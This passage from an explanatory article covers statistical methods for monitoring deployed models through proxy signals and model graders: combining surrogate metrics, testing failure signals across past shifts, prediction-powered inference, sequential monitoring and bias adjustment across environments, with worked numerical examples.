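Here *Δ^N* is the true effect on the long-term outcome, *Δ^P* the true effect on the proxy and *Ξ* the variance of the noise in measuring *Δ^P*. The numerator is high when the two true effects move together. The denominator grows when the noise is large compared with the real differences between experiments.

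Suppose one proxy has a true correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, but its noise ratio (the variance of its noise divided by the variance of its true effects) is 8. Its quality is 0.9/√(1 + 8) = 0.30. A less noisy proxy with a correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.56 is better, with a quality of 0.40. With sixteen times as many users, the noise ratios fall by a factor of sixteen, and the qualities become 0.73 and 0.49. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. A bank branch with fifty applications a week might need a different failure signal than the bank's head office does.

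Tripuraneni and colleagues combine several proxies by choosing the weights that maximise the quality of the weighted sum. If two proxies carry nearly the same information, the method doesn't give high weights to both. It also has to estimate the true effects, because the proxy and the outcome are measured on the same users, so noise affects both and can make a proxy look better than it is. In their synthetic example, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2 and the noise a correlation of 0.7, which implies a correlation of about 0.53 between the measured effects.

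They learned the weights on three quarters of the experiments and tested the method on the rest. *Sensitivity* is how often a metric shows a statistically significant effect. The *proxy score* rises when the metric and the measured long-term outcome both show a significant effect in the same direction, and falls when the effects are in opposite directions.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Quality |
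|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Combination from an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Single metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Single metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Single metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Metric 1 rarely showed an effect, while metric 2 often showed one but agreed less well with the outcome. The new combination had the highest score and quality, though its lead over the earlier method was small. Its quality was still only 0.30, which under the researchers' model implies that the measured proxy and the true long-term effect have the same sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

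The method assumes that past and future experiments come from the same population, and Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that it may not suit settings that change a lot. This is a serious limitation for an operator who wants a signal to work after a shift.

### A test for failure signals

An operator can adapt the idea by treating each past shift as one experiment. The records have to include harmless shifts as well as failures, and some shifts that disrupted the signals themselves, as Zuo and Wang's method for choosing variables also requires. The test has five steps:

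1. List past shifts whose labels are now complete, and use the tolerance to mark each one as harmful or harmless.
2. Group them by kind, such as new regions, price rises and data faults.
3. Leave out one kind. On the others, set each signal's threshold so that it goes off in at most 10% of harmless shifts.
4. Apply that threshold to the kind left out. Record the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the delay between the start of the failure and the alarm.
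5. Repeat for every kind.

Suppose the fictional lender has records of 12 harmful shifts and 60 harmless ones, each divided equally among three kinds of shift. Each cell below gives the harmful shifts detected out of 4, then the false alarms out of 20.

| Signal | New regions | Price rises | Data faults | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in inputs | 4, 19 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1 week |
| Overrides by loan officers | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 3 weeks |
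| Missed first instalments | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | 7 weeks |

The change in inputs and the overrides each detect 7 of the 12 failures, but the change in inputs gives 20 false alarms and the overrides give 6. New regions cause nearly all of the 20. If the lender had included harmless new regions when it set the threshold, it would not have discovered that the change in inputs gives too many false alarms under a kind of shift missing from the data used to set the threshold.

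Missed instalments detect two more failures than overrides do, but four weeks later. The lender should count each failure that a signal misses as a one-year delay, because the labels would take a year to reveal it. Otherwise, a signal that detects only the most obvious failures will look fast.

With so few failures, the comparison is rough. Detecting 9 of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 43% to 95%, and the difference between 9 and 7 detections could easily be chance. The lender can add cases by putting artificial faults into old labelled data, but real faults may look different. If it tries many signals, it should also hold out one kind of shift for testing the signal it chooses, because the best score among many signals is usually partly luck.

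### Adding the average gap

A signal that passes this test may still give the wrong error rate. If people can label a random sample, an operator can measure how far off the signal is and correct for it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a general form of this correction and traces the version for averages to a long-standing method in survey sampling.

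Let *y_i* be 1 if answer *i* is a failure and 0 if not, and let *f_i* be 1 if a model grader flags it. For a batch of *N* answers,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - f_i)$$

This is true by simple algebra. The operator can calculate the share of flagged answers exactly, because the grader has checked the whole batch. The average gap between label and grader is unknown, but the average gap in a random sample of *n* answers is an unbiased estimate of it. The corrected estimate is therefore

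$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

with a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two variances are those of the gap and of the grader's verdicts. The grader can be poor without biasing the estimate, but the operator must not have trained or adjusted it on the labelled sample.

Suppose a grader flags 4% of 100,000 answers, and people then check 400 answers chosen at random.

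| | Failure | Good answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 368 | 382 |
| Total | 28 | 372 | 400 |

In the 400 labeled answers, people find 28 failures and the grader flags 18 answers, so the average gap is 10/400, or 2.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 4% + 2.5% = 6.5%, give or take about 2.1 points. The labels alone give 28/400 = 7%, give or take 2.5 points. The corrected figure is lower because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged answers than the batch (4.5% against 4%).

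The grader saves a modest number of labels. Without it, the company would need about 585 to get the same margin. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance of the gap is roughly the share of answers on which the grader and people disagree (4.5% here), and the variance of the labels is roughly the share of failures (7% here). A grader that disagreed with people on 9% of answers would therefore make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone.

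*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the grader's verdicts by a weight, which can fall to zero if the grader is useless. It reports that the weighted version is essentially never worse than the labels alone or the unweighted correction. In the example, the best weight is about 0.74, which gives an estimate of 6.6%, give or take 2.0 points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the correction on six scientific questions, such as how many galaxies have spiral arms and how much of the Amazon rainforest has disappeared. It needed 15% to 60% fewer labels than the standard method to reach the same conclusion. Without the correction, intervals computed from the predictions missed the true value in every case.

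### How the correction fails

The sample has to be random. Suppose the company instead uses 400 answers that users complained about, and people find 120 failures among them while the grader flags 40. The gap is 20 points, which gives a corrected failure rate of 24%. That estimate is too high because the answers in the sample are worse than usual.

The correction is less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose 0.1% of answers are failures, and the grader flags half of them and nothing else. A random sample of 400 answers has an 82% chance of containing none of the failures that the grader missed. The measured gap is then zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of 0.05%, give or take 0.014 points. The true rate is twice as high, well outside that narrow margin. Finding no missed failures in 400 answers only shows, with 95% confidence, that the grader misses failures in less than about 0.75%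 of answers.

People also become worse at finding failures when failures are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe how labellers miss more positive cases when they see few of them. They ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, and varied how many positive cases appeared among the practice images with known answers. They recommend adjusting that share, asking labellers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and then recalibrating those probabilities. If people in the chatbot example missed a fifth of the failures, the 28 they found would really be 35, and no amount of correction towards their labels would reveal the other seven. (In hospitals, treatment can make the labels wrong too.)

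The correction can also go out of date. Suppose an update raises the true failure rate to 10%, but the grader doesn't flag the new failures. It still flags 4%, so adding last month's gap still gives an estimate of 6.5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some shifts of a known type. For example, they used labelled images of plankton from 2013 to count plankton in 2014. The main change was how common plankton were, a label shift, and the adjusted interval contained the true count. For a concept shift such as the chatbot update, the company needs new labels.

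### Spending a small label budget

One way to get new labels is to check a few cases continuously. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses the corrected estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. In its experiments, one labelled case and fifteen unlabelled ones arrived at each step.

In a test that gradually added noise to images, the classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. The corrected monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm. In a test on a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The corrected monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the label-only monitor at about step 530. Better synthetic labels shortened the delay. With the weight tuned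 during the test, the alarm came at step 509 on average with labels from a small model and at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1.

The gain over labels alone is limited, and even the fastest of these alarms needed about 160 labels after the error passed the limit. The main experiments also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and lowering that chance would delay the alarms.

The operator can also make some cases more likely to be labeled than others, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection and weights the labels to match. A case with twice the usual chance counts half as much. But if the chatbot company used half of its 400 labels on flagged answers, the margin would rise from 2.1 to 2.5 points, because flagged answers make up only 4% of the batch and most of the uncertainty is about failures among the other 96%. The best split, about 34 flagged answers and 366 others,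 gives a margin of 1.9 points.

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) refines this idea by repeatedly picking the next case to label from all those remaining, favouring cases where the predictor is uncertain. The method can also retrain the predictor as labels arrive. Across eight datasets, it was more efficient in the vast majority of settings than an earlier method that had to accept or skip each case in a fixed order. Comparisons with simpler methods, including random sampling, were mixed, and the extra adaptivity sometimes made the estimates less precise. The paper also compares the method with Prediction-Powered Active Testing, another 2026 method, whose published experiments chose cases adaptively but used a fixed predictor for the correction. For a company with a few hundred labels a month, a random sample is a reasonable starting point.

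### Learning from the gaps in past environments

Sometimes the new environment has no labels, but there are records of how far off the proxy was in earlier environments. In *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) use those records to widen the proxy's margin of error. They assume that the proxy's bias in each environment, including the new one, is drawn from the same normal distribution, with mean *ρ* and variance *γ²*.

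The method needs only the past estimates and their margins, not the individual cases. It estimates *ρ* by the average difference between proxy and truth. To estimate *γ²*, it takes the variance of those differences and subtracts the part that sampling error explains. The 95% interval for the new environment is

$$\hat{\theta}^* - \hat{\rho} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\sigma_*^2 + \hat{\gamma}^2}$$

where *θ̂\** is the new proxy estimate and *σ_\*²* its sampling variance.

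Suppose the chatbot company has checked 400 answers in each of the past ten months, and the grader's figure was on average 2.5 points too low. The differences have a variance of 2.1 squared points, of which sampling error explains 1.1, so *γ̂²* is 1.0. If the grader flags 4% of answers this month, the estimate is 6.5%, give or take 2.0 points, with no new labels. Because ten months is a short record, the average bias is uncertain too, and allowing for that widens the margin to about 2.2 points. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues account for this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the past environments.

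In the simulations, the relation between inputs and outcome varied between environments. Intervals based on the ordinary correction missed the true value more often as the samples grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. The adjustment largely prevented this, but with only five environments the adjusted intervals sometimes still missed too often unless they were computed by resampling.

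They also tested it on two real problems: estimating the share of toxic comments on 25 news sites from a classifier's scores, and estimating the long-term effects of experiments from predicted outcomes. *Overlap* is the share of cases in which the proxy's 95% interval overlapped the one calculated from true outcomes. *Width* is the width of the proxy's interval relative to the one from true outcomes.

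| Problem | Overlap before | Overlap after | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 64% | 96% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Long-term effects | 68% | 100% | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The unadjusted intervals were clearly too narrow. But overlap is a lenient test, since wide intervals overlap easily, and two intervals can overlap even if the proxy's interval doesn't contain the true value. The adjusted intervals for long-term effects were almost three times as wide as those from true outcomes, so they would often be too wide to base a decision on.

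Both problems concern outcomes, but the same calculation works for a model's error rate if the operator has past error rates to compare with the proxy. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation can't correct for a change unlike any in the records. The chatbot update that produces failures the grader doesn't recognise could be such a change.

Even a small monthly sample offers some protection against this. In the example, 3.5% of answers are normally failures that the grader misses. If the company checks 100 random answers a month and investigates whenever it finds eight or more missed failures, it will raise a false alarm in about 2.5% of months when nothing has changed. If an update raises the share of missed failures to 10%, the company will notice in the first month about four times out of five.
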